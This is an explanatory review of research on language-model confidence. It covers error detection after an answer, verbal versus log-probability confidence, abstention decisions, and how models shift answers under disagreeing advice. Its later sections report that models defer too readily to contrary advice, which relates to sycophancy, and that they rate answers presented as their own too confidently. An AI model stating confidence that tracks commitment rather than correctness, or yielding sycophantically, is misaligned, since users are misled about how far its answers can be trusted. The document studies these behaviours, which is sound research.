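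The argument that greedy decoding leaves no basis for detecting errors is weaker for answers of several tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it doesn't always find the most probable answer. Suppose a question about a US president gives "John" a probability of 0.55 and "Thomas" 0.45. If "John" is followed by "Adams" half the time and "Thomas" is always followed by "Jefferson", greedy decoding writes "John Adams", which has a total probability of 0.275, instead of "Thomas Jefferson", which has 0.45. A model could therefore use the original probabilities alone to change its answer to a better one. The case for a separate evaluation rests on the measurements, especially the finding that log-probabilities don't predict which errors Gemma rejects.

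### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish recall, producing something from memory, from recognition, judging something already in front of you. Someone who can't recall the name for a hare's nest might guess "burrow" and recognize at once that it isn't right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares writing an answer to recall. The question triggers a stored association, and the token probabilities reflect how strongly it was triggered, whether or not the association is true. At the post-answer token, the network has both the question and the finished answer, so it can assess how well they fit together. This is closer to recognition.

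If that is what happens, the network should be able to evaluate answers it didn't write. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate three kinds of wrong answers. They labeled every answer in the prompt as "the candidate's", including Gemma's own.

| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible but wrong | 31% | 2.57 |
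| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's verdicts clearly depend on how well an answer fits the question. But Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly by itself, so it could have rejected a supplied answer by recalling the right one and comparing the two. To separate evaluation from recall, researchers would need to test whether Gemma can pick out the right answer, when shown it, to questions it gets wrong by itself. The table also can't show whether Gemma favours its own answers, because its errors fall on the questions where its knowledge is weakest.

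The advantage of recognition may also depend on how well a model has learned a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used made-up facts to control what models had seen in training. Models were better at verifying these facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The paper cites an earlier test that found no such gap for Qwen 2 on questions about real facts.

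### A signal with a backup

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ablating the post-answer token alone changed Gemma's d′ for catching errors by at most 0.06 in any layer, which suggests that error detection didn't depend on that token. Ablating the last token of the answer abolished error detection in the early and middle layers.

Other results show that the post-answer token is still involved. When the researchers corrupted the answer, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer token in layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. Ablating the last answer token in layer 27 left d′ at 0.82, but ablating the post-answer token there as well left it at 0.31. The two positions probably carry much of the same information, so either can partly substitute for the other. Qwen showed the same pattern.

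Disturbing the post-answer token alone makes no difference to error detection. This is evidence against an evaluation with its own place in the network, though not against a separate evaluation altogether. Only the post-answer token lets researchers disturb the evaluation without touching the answer. The last answer token carries both the answer and any evaluation of it, so damaging it could disrupt the evaluation by removing the answer being judged.

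Some of Qwen's apparent error detection didn't depend on the answer. When the answer was corrupted, Qwen's d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83, probably because the question itself indicates how hard it is. More than half of Qwen's sensitivity could therefore come from the kind of cue that sceptics point to. Gemma lost nearly all its sensitivity in the same test, which is much better evidence that it evaluates the particular answer.

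### Does the extra information concern correctness?

Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than log-probabilities did, scoring 0.74 against 0.76 in the April study and 0.71 against 0.75 in the March study. It might be expected to do better if Gemma's evaluation had evidence that its answer didn't use. So the 38 per cent of extra variance helps to predict Gemma's stated confidence, but doesn't make that confidence a better indicator of whether an answer is right.

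Two measures can score equally well but carry different information, in which case combining them would work better than using either alone. The verdicts suggest that something like this happens in Gemma. Whether an answer was correct predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.84, while the answer's average log-probability predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.67. If the verdict's information about correctness came only from that log-probability, the verdict could hardly follow correctness more closely than it follows the log-probability. This is good evidence that the verdict reflects extra information, though a fuller measure of the first-order state might account for some of it.

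In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made a much fuller comparison. Their classifier predicted errors from the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities, the model's explicit confidence and the agreement among repeated answers. They then measured how much adding the model's activations improved the predictions. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the comparison also included its full response. In a second task, where an error meant inventing an identifier that didn't exist, the gains were at most about 0.004, but Qwen's invented identifiers were so easy to detect that they left almost no room for improvement.

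The multiple-choice gains are small but statistically reliable. They may be underestimates, because Li and colleagues read the activations at the answer rather than at the post-answer token. Still, they are a useful corrective to studies that report only how well a probe does by itself, because a probe can score highly by picking up information already available from the model's outputs.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points to a similar limit in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Activations early in the reasoning, before the model stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct. Across different questions, they added little to what the difficulty of the question already predicted. They could still help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is the same. Information about correctness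 can evidently start to form before there is an answer to evaluate.

Some of the variance in verbal confidence has other sources. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated ratings to a compact circuit, and intervening on it substantially improved calibration. Such a circuit would make ratings differ from log-probabilities without adding evidence about the answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the directions for stated confidence and for accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B were almost at right angles, so moving along one produces almost no movement along the other.

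Smaller models can be worse at stating the information they have about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. The spread of the model's probability over possible tokens distinguishes right from wrong answers much better, so a first-order signal of this kind is the better choice for such models.

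### One set of weights

In a brain, the decision and its evaluation might depend on different areas. A transformer applies the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, at every position. A false association in those weights can affect both the answer and its evaluation. In the second-order model, such shared errors make mistakes harder to catch, and Gemma did confirm 68 per cent of its wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Teplica and colleagues in which the same parts of a network contributed to both accuracy and estimates of uncertainty.

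A model that uses the same weights to produce and evaluate an answer can still perform a second-order computation, since Fleming and Daw allow the signals for the decision and for confidence to come from the same neurons at different times. The evaluation would then be separate in the sense that the network applies the same knowledge to a different input, which now includes the answer.

The neuroscientists' best test is also hard to apply to language models. A lesion that impairs confidence but spares accuracy is informative because it could have impaired both. In these experiments, the model had already written its answer when the researchers intervened, so the intervention could not have affected the answer's accuracy. A closer equivalent would be to damage some of the network's weights before it answers and see whether it still answers equally well but loses the ability to catch its errors.

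The two studies also leave out the post-decisional model, comparing the second-order account only with a first-order one based on log-probabilities. But further processing after the answer, using knowledge that the answer didn't use, could also be described as late evidence. The fit isn't exact, because late evidence in that model means sensory signals still in transit, while a network's knowledge is already stored, but the results don't rule the model out.

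*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little evidence of the privileged access that sceptics ask for. It trained Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam-style questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, and being the more capable model mattered more than being the one that had answered. This fits the recognition account well, because any well-informed reader can judge whether an answer suits a question. It suggests that a model can evaluate an answer separately from producing it without relying on knowledge of itself.

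### Which models show it

The March interventions covered Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B, while the April ones covered only Gemma and Qwen. All three are open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, ran both studies. The cached-retrieval account has been influential, and both *Wired for Overconfidence* and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cite it, but these citations don't show that another laboratory has repeated the swaps and blocked links. The studies of 70-billion-parameter models compared predictions of correctness and didn't look for a stored evaluation after the answer. Only the companies that own the largest commercial models can run these interventions on them.

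The pattern also varies between the models and tasks the researchers tested. Across all of Qwen's answers, log-probabilities predicted its verdicts better than verbal confidence did (0.75 against 0.70). Verbal confidence was the better predictor only among Qwen's errors. Gemma's stated confidence barely predicted its verdicts on the sentence task. The probe at the post-answer token predicted the verdicts well in both cases, so the evidence for the stored signal is more consistent than the evidence that verbal confidence expresses it.

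*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extended the probing to Gemma 4 31B in June. At the last token of the question, a probe could hardly predict whether the coming answer would be correct (AUROC 0.53). At the post-answer token it reached 0.66, so information about correctness does appear once the model has answered. But this was no better than combining the model's log-probabilities and stated confidence. The same activations were far better at predicting whether Gemma 4 would later keep its answer (AUROC 0.94).

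## Does stated confidence track truth or commitment?

In all three neuroscience models, confidence is an estimate of the chance that a choice is correct. Researchers can prompt a language model for that estimate, but the number it gives may measure something else. Gemma 4's activations just after an answer mainly predicted whether it would keep that answer, so its verbal confidence might reflect commitment, meaning its readiness to stand by an answer. To separate commitment from correctness, researchers need a confidence rating for each answer, a record of whether the answer was right, and a later decision to keep or withhold it.

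### Four phases of abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. Daw also co-developed the second-order model. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

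In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded their log-probability confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate run, they asked the models for verbal confidence on a ten-step scale. In the second phase, the models could abstain and were told that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right, a modest gain for so many abstentions, given that it got 63.7 per cent of all questions right in the first phase.

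Nobody had told the models how sure they needed to be, so the researchers inferred a threshold from their behaviour. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, they fitted

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ − b₁ × confidence)))

where b₀ and b₁ are constants for each model. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, which is b₀/b₁. It was about 77 per cent for GPT-4o, 74 for DeepSeek, 68 for Qwen and only 38 for Gemma. At a confidence of 60 per cent, then, Gemma would usually answer and GPT-4o would usually abstain. GPT-4o's first-phase confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

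In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma towards higher or lower confidence. They derived the steering direction from 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured its best answer over abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of new questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

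This is causal evidence, but the probability of abstaining helped define the direction, so we would expect a push along it to change how often Gemma abstains. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to confidence shifting from the abstain option to the answers, and 26 per cent to a change in how Gemma acted on its confidence. The 67 per cent figure is hard to interpret because their measure of this shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and under greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when that option is the most probable.

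In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. All four abstained more as the level rose. A model that was 80 per cent confident and followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the level passed 80. DeepSeek switched at 76, Qwen at 67, Gemma at 54 and GPT-4o at 46. Gemma had hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers used the most effective of 20 paraphrases. As with Qwen 2.5 on the contrast task, the number in the prompt was a poor substitute for a real cutoff.

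### A weaker signal with its own influence

Verbal confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet it improved the prediction of abstention in all four, even after the researchers took account of log-probability confidence and several features of the questions. (For DeepSeek in the fourth phase, the improvement was tiny.)

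Gemma's activations just before its first-phase answer still predicted second-phase abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed what the two measures could explain. The first-phase prompt had offered no way to abstain. The remaining information did not seem to be about which answers were right, because a correctness probe trained at the same position predicted abstention at chance (0.51) after the same adjustment.

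Kumaran and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a second-order evaluation but do not claim that it establishes one. The evaluation is odd, though, because it helps predict what the model will do but is a poor guide to whether the model is right.

### The decision–truth gap

In June, Kumaran compared these two kinds of prediction directly. A model answered a question and, in a separate run, rated its confidence. It then saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The rating prompt did not mention this later choice.

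The study covered four models that answered directly and four that reasoned in writing first. (Qwen 3 235B appears in both groups, with its reasoning switched off and on.) For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first term compares answers the model keeps with answers it withholds, and the second compares right answers with wrong ones. On factual questions, Gemma 4's verbal confidence scored about 0.80 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, a gap of about 0.27. The table gives the gaps for the models that answered directly, on four-option factual questions and ten-option science questions.

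| Model | Verbal, factual | Verbal, science | Log-probability, factual | Log-probability, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The median gap is +0.13 for verbal confidence and +0.02 for log-probability confidence. GPT-4o is a partial exception because its two gaps are nearly the same on factual questions. In the reasoning models, the verbal gap is positive in 15 of 16 model-test combinations, with a median of +0.16.

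### A perfectly calibrated rating would show a gap too

A positive gap can arise even when a rating estimates only correctness, not commitment. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 90 per cent and half at 60 per cent, and the answers in each half are correct exactly that often. If it withholds every answer rated below 75 per cent, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some answers rated 90 per cent are wrong and many rated 60 per cent are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap is +0.30, larger than any in the table.

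The gap arises because the model's decision depends on the rating itself, whereas the truth of a particular answer depends on more than its probability. Kumaran accepts this, and agrees that the raw gap can't rule out that models simply abstain when their verbal confidence falls below a threshold. The small gaps for log-probabilities can't rule it out either, because they would also be small if models applied their threshold to something closer to verbal confidence.

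The size of the gap also depends on how much more often the model withholds wrong answers than right ones. On factual questions, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9 per cent of its wrong answers and 14.1 per cent of its right ones. When abstention is so weakly related to correctness, a measure that predicts abstention well can hardly predict correctness well too.

### Subtracting the evidence for the answer

To go further, Kumaran sets out two accounts of where the rating comes from:

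- **Account 1:** verbal confidence = truth signal + noise
- **Account 2:** verbal confidence = truth signal + commitment signal

The truth signal is the model's evidence that the answer is correct, and the commitment signal is unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when the total falls below a cutoff.

The test uses log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the truth signal. Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict each verbal rating from log-probability confidence and kept the residual, the part of the rating the line does not explain. Kumaran reasons that under Account 1 the residual is only noise, so it should predict nothing. Under Account 2, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

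The results seemed to fit Account 2. Across the eight combinations in the table, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse subtraction, the part of log-probability confidence that verbal confidence did not explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

However, the test separates the accounts only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If the noise enters before the model compares the total with the cutoff, the residual will predict abstention under Account 1 as well, because the two equations then differ only in the name of the last term. Suppose the truth signal is 0.70 and the cutoff is 0.65. Noise of −0.10 lowers the total to 0.60, and the model abstains. A commitment signal of −0.10 has the same effect.

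In a transformer, such "noise" would be a consistent misjudgement of particular answers. A model might overestimate the chance that a familiar-looking name is correct, rate that answer highly and keep it. Its rating would be inaccurate but still an estimate of correctness. Kumaran agrees that an inaccurate subjective estimate can still count as confidence.

The subtraction also removed very little, because log-probability confidence explained only 2 to 16 per cent of the variance in the verbal ratings. The residuals kept most of the variation in the original ratings, so it is unsurprising that they usually still predicted abstention, though in GPT-4o on factual questions they barely did (0.54). It is more informative that they mostly lost the ratings' slight ability to predict correctness. Verbal confidence evidently added little information about whether an answer was correct beyond what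 the log-probabilities provided.

The analysis therefore rules out the view that verbal confidence is the log-probability evidence plus errors that affect only the report. Something else influences both the rating and the decision, which could be commitment or a shared misjudgement. Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for the rating could help distinguish the two. The rating should fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates correctness.

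### Directions for deciding and being right

Kumaran also compared two probes of Gemma 4's activations after the answer, one trained to predict the later decision and one to predict correctness. The directions they used were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. The answers formed two clusters along the decision direction, and the smaller contained 15.7 per cent of them, close to the 15.3 per cent that Gemma 4 later withheld. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern.

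The clusters suggest that something close to a yes-or-no decision existed before the model was prompted for one. The right angle is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, and a probe that predicts correctness only moderately well gives an uncertain direction.

Steering provides a better test. Kumaran took the direction for high verbal confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the direction for high log-probability confidence. When he pushed the activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence, Gemma 4 abstained more often. Pushing the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. Steering along the part specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence can influence the decision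 to abstain. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

### A failure to report what the network contains

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar explain a similar separation differently. They argue that the network contains a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when producing a rating. They trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations from before it began answering, and the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts.

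In their main prompt, Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to solve it. The model had no answer yet, so commitment to one can't explain why its ratings differed from its accuracy. The two explanations are still compatible, because Miao and Ungar identify information that the rating leaves out, while Kumaran asks what the rating contains instead.

Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution in the same reply. With a different method of finding the directions, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction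 to solve the problem must have been enough to change the cosine.

They then used the probe's estimate to decide how strongly to steer each rating. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The improvement depends on a probe that the researchers trained with known answers, and a developer with such a probe could display its estimate instead of steering the rating.

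*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a match between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. This differs from usual calibration because a model can faithfully express an internal confidence that is badly wrong. Miao and Ungar's repair improves both kinds of calibration only because their probe had learned to predict accuracy.

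Training can also make confidence ratings track correctness more closely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B to give better-calibrated ratings moved many of its wrong answers from the high-confidence group to the low one, without reducing answer quality. So a weak link between verbal confidence and correctness isn't a fixed property of language models. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that control caution and style without tying them closely to correctness, but the June study did not test this.

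### When opting out is the measure

Kepecs measured a rat's confidence by its willingness to wait, and Kiani and Shadlen measured a monkey's by whether it chose the sure bet. Researchers can't test whether such a measure predicts opting out better than it predicts accuracy, because the measure is the opting-out behavior itself. If something unrelated to correctness also made an animal more willing to wait, a researcher would need a second measure of its confidence to make this comparison.

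The animals had a reason to base their decisions on the chance of being right, because their rewards depended on it. The language models had no such rewards, only advice to be careful. When Kumaran removed that advice, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72 to 35 per cent. The verbal gaps remained, but without stated penalties for errors and for abstaining, we can't say which answers the models should have withheld.

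People can give both a confidence rating and a later decision. Kumaran notes that human studies have shown that confidence guides later choices, but have typically not compared this with how well the same confidence tracks accuracy, so it is too early to treat the gap as a difference between people and machines.

### Reading a stated percentage

If a model states 90 per cent confidence in an answer, a user can expect it to keep that answer when given the chance to abstain. The stated confidence is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The decision to keep the answer is not independent confirmation either, because it seems to draw on much of the same internal state as the stated confidence.

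When a model answers multiple-choice questions directly, its log-probabilities, if available, predict correctness better than its verbal confidence does. In Kumaran's analysis of correctness, the verbal measures typically added only about 2 per cent of what all the measures together could explain. When models reason before answering, their log-probabilities near the end of the reasoning are often extreme, and verbal confidence was the better predictor of correctness in four of the seven comparisons. For Qwen 3 on the science questions, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.54 for log-probabilities.

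A user can also correct a model's stated confidence using its past accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues did this statistically and cut the calibration error of verbal confidence from 0.16–0.27 to about 0.03 or less. But GPT-4o's verbal confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55 in that study, where 0.5 is chance, and this kind of correction can't improve that. Once its ratings match its record, most of them must therefore be close to its overall accuracy of 64 per cent.

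## What happens when the answer is challenged?

A language model that keeps its answer when it could abstain may still have reason to drop it when someone disagrees, depending on how sure the model was and how reliable the other party is.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. An observer is 70 per cent confident in A, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says B. The adviser had a 30 per cent chance of saying B if A is right, and a 70 per cent chance if B is right. By Bayes' rule,

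confidence in A = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5

An ideal observer who is 70 per cent confident in A over B should become undecided when an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says B, because the two opinions cancel out. If the adviser had said A, confidence should have risen to 84 per cent. Disagreement therefore moves this observer further (20 points) than agreement does (14 points), because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. An adviser who is right half the time should have no effect, and the observer should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence.

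This calculation assumes that the two make their errors independently. If both learned from the same faulty textbook, their agreement is worth less.

### Confident people and contrary evidence

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage et al., 2020) compared people with this ideal. As in the two-burst experiment by Fleming, van der Putten and Daw, the second burst of dots always moved the same way as the first, so it contradicted every wrong choice. This time, people rated their confidence before the second burst and judged the direction again after it.

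The researchers wanted to raise confidence without raising accuracy. In one version of the first burst of moving dots, 15 per cent moved the wrong way, and in the other 5 per cent did. Software adjusted the share moving the right way until people were equally accurate on both. The 15 per cent version made the 28 people in the first study slightly more confident, by about 2.4 points on average. People whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69).

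High confidence could reduce changes of mind by starting the running total of evidence closer to the bound for the original choice, or by giving the new dots less weight when they contradict that choice. The table shows both effects after a wrong first choice, for a second burst with a drift of 1 and bounds at ±1.

| | Errors corrected | Average time to correct | Average time to repeat the error |
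|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 88% | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |
| Start halfway to the wrong bound | 64% | 0.99 s | 0.42 s |
| Drift cut to about 0.3 | 64% | 0.97 s | 0.97 s |

A head start and a weaker drift reduce corrections by the same amount, but we can tell them apart by response times. A head start makes people repeat the error quickly and correct it slowly, whereas a weaker drift slows both responses equally.

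The difference matters because a head start can be reasonable. Someone who had strong evidence for their first choice should carry that evidence over to the second. But someone who gives the same dots less weight just because they contradict the first choice is misusing the new evidence.

In the second study, 23 people could give their final answer as soon as they were ready. Rollwage and colleagues fitted ten versions of the drift-diffusion model to the participants' choices and response times. In the best version, confidence changed both the starting point and the drift, and the effect on drift was stronger.

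The third study tested for the same effects in 25 people using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The researchers trained a classifier to tell "left" choices from "right" ones during the first burst, then applied it during the second. The slope of its output showed how fast the brain was accumulating evidence. After a confident choice, the slope was steeper for supporting evidence and nearly flat for contrary evidence. The researchers found no shift in the starting point in their first analysis, but in a broader one they found that the original decision reappeared earlier in the second burst when confidence was high.

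These results are good evidence that people process new information differently once they are sure, but weaker evidence that confidence is the cause, because the researchers raised it only slightly. For example, a bias toward the right lasting a few trials might lead someone both to make confident rightward errors and to underweight the leftward dots that follow. Rollwage and colleagues note that ignoring contrary evidence could help when new information is distracting or misleading, but the new information in their task was always useful.

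### A second opinion for a language model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave language models a similar test, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The adviser agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. (It didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely.)

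The second prompt included the model's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Hiding the first answer isn't possible with people, who remember what they chose. The researchers measured confidence in the *first* answer, whether or not the model kept it, using logits scaled to match accuracy.

The next table shows what happened when the adviser disagreed, averaged over all levels of accuracy. The last two columns give final confidence minus the ideal observer's.

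| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

When the first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered confidence by about 30 points too much in all three models that the researchers could measure. When it was visible, the two Gemma models switched much less often. Gemma 3 27B ended up close to the ideal on average, but only because two large errors cancelled out. GPT-4o switched almost as often as when the answer was hidden. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, couldn't use the advice sensibly and switched more often when the adviser agreed with it.

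All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition. The same two tendencies appeared in Gemma's answers to four-option factual questions. A statistical model fitted to those answers predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics questions well.

### How much does disagreement count?

Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the ideal change. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, and supporting advice changed it by 1.10 times the ideal amount. The figures were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that models give special weight to advice that contradicts them.

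However, these ratios exaggerate the difference because confidence can't rise above 100 per cent. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent confident and counts every piece of advice twice, whichever side it supports. If an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees, the observer's confidence rises to 99.3 per cent instead of the ideal 97.3, which is only 1.3 times the ideal increase. If the adviser disagrees, confidence falls to 36 per cent instead of 69, which is 2.6 times the ideal decrease. An observer who treated both kinds of advice alike could therefore produce much of the gap.

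Other evidence suggests that language models overweight new information in general. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) had models estimate a proportion from earlier observations and then 16 new ones. Three models gave the new observations a weight of 0.32 to 0.38, compared with 0.20 for a Bayesian observer.

Worthless advice is a better test of whether disagreement has an effect of its own, because it adds no information even if it is counted twice. When the adviser was right 50 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 12B's prompt included that figure and described it as no better than chance. Gemma still usually switched when this adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. An ideal observer would have kept any answer with a confidence above 50 per cent. When the adviser was right 60 or 70 per cent of the time, the confidence Gemma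 needed to usually keep its answer was 92 or 96 per cent, whereas an ideal observer would have needed 60 or 70.

Some of these switches happened by chance, because the software sampled the answers. GPT-4o switched on 35.2 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. But chance alone would not have made Gemma switch on most trials where it was, for example, 70 per cent confident. Merely mentioning the other option seems to have made Gemma more likely to choose it.

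Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. This is close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For factual questions, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy as updating towards a user's belief by more than its value as evidence justifies. But the advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the user's approval mattered. This could be tested with the method in *BASIL* (2025), which attributes an opinion first to an unspecified person and then to the user. Any extra shift towards the opinion in the second case must come from who holds it.

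Models don't always yield when challenged. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated their answers, and a model that defended its answer didn't become less confident after criticism. This conflicts less with the advice experiment than it seems to, because the models that lost the most confidence would have changed their answers and been excluded from the comparison. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) followed models through repeated attempts at persuasion. Those that were eventually persuaded had usually started with lower confidence, which fell further with each round.

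### The pull of a visible answer

When the adviser's answer was blanked out, the second prompt contained no new information about the city. With its first answer also hidden, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence barely changed. When it could see its first answer, its confidence rose by 21 points and it never changed its answer.

Confidence here is the probability the model gives to an answer letter, so any tendency to repeat a visible letter also counts as confidence. To check whether the model was simply copying, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when they showed its real answer. So it was still processing the question, although it could still tend to repeat the visible letter on harder questions.

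In another test, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model switched 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. The effect evidently depended on the model treating the answer as its own.

Kumaran and colleagues note that people also favour options they have already chosen. Like people, the models were less likely to change their answers when they were more confident, and they gave more weight to more accurate advisers. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 language models on tasks adapted from human research and found that their evaluations also favoured their earlier choices.

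The models' response to contradiction looks less human. Rollwage and colleagues' participants gave too little weight to contrary evidence once they were confident, while the models gave it too much. But the two experiments aren't a fair comparison of people and machines, because the participants saw direct evidence in the form of moving dots, while the models were given advice, which is someone else's conclusion.

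*What's the Difference?* (2026) provides a closer comparison, in which people made a medical self-diagnosis and then heard an AI system's opinion. Their confidence rose substantially when the AI agreed and barely fell on average when it disagreed. After disagreement, confidence rose in some cases and fell in others, and people often switched to the AI's diagnosis. They too could be deferential, even though their average confidence hardly showed it. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people also rely too much on overconfident advisers and only partly correct for the overconfidence.

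### The same answer in another message

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested ownership more directly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They placed an answer to a multiple-choice exam question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open-weight models and measured confidence in three ways.

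Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's part of the conversation on all three measures:

- 15.8 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true"
- 18.1 points when the model gave a percentage
- 26.8 points when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high"

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is an average for one measure, and individual models varied widely. On the phrases, the gap was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2's gap was 8 to 22 points, depending on the measure. On mathematics problems, common misconceptions and open-ended exam questions, the average gaps ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

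In the multiple-choice test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so most of these answers weren't really its own and three out of four were wrong. The model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 per cent, but the total was between 198 and 315 per cent on average. When the same options came from the user, the total was still between 135 and 243 per cent.

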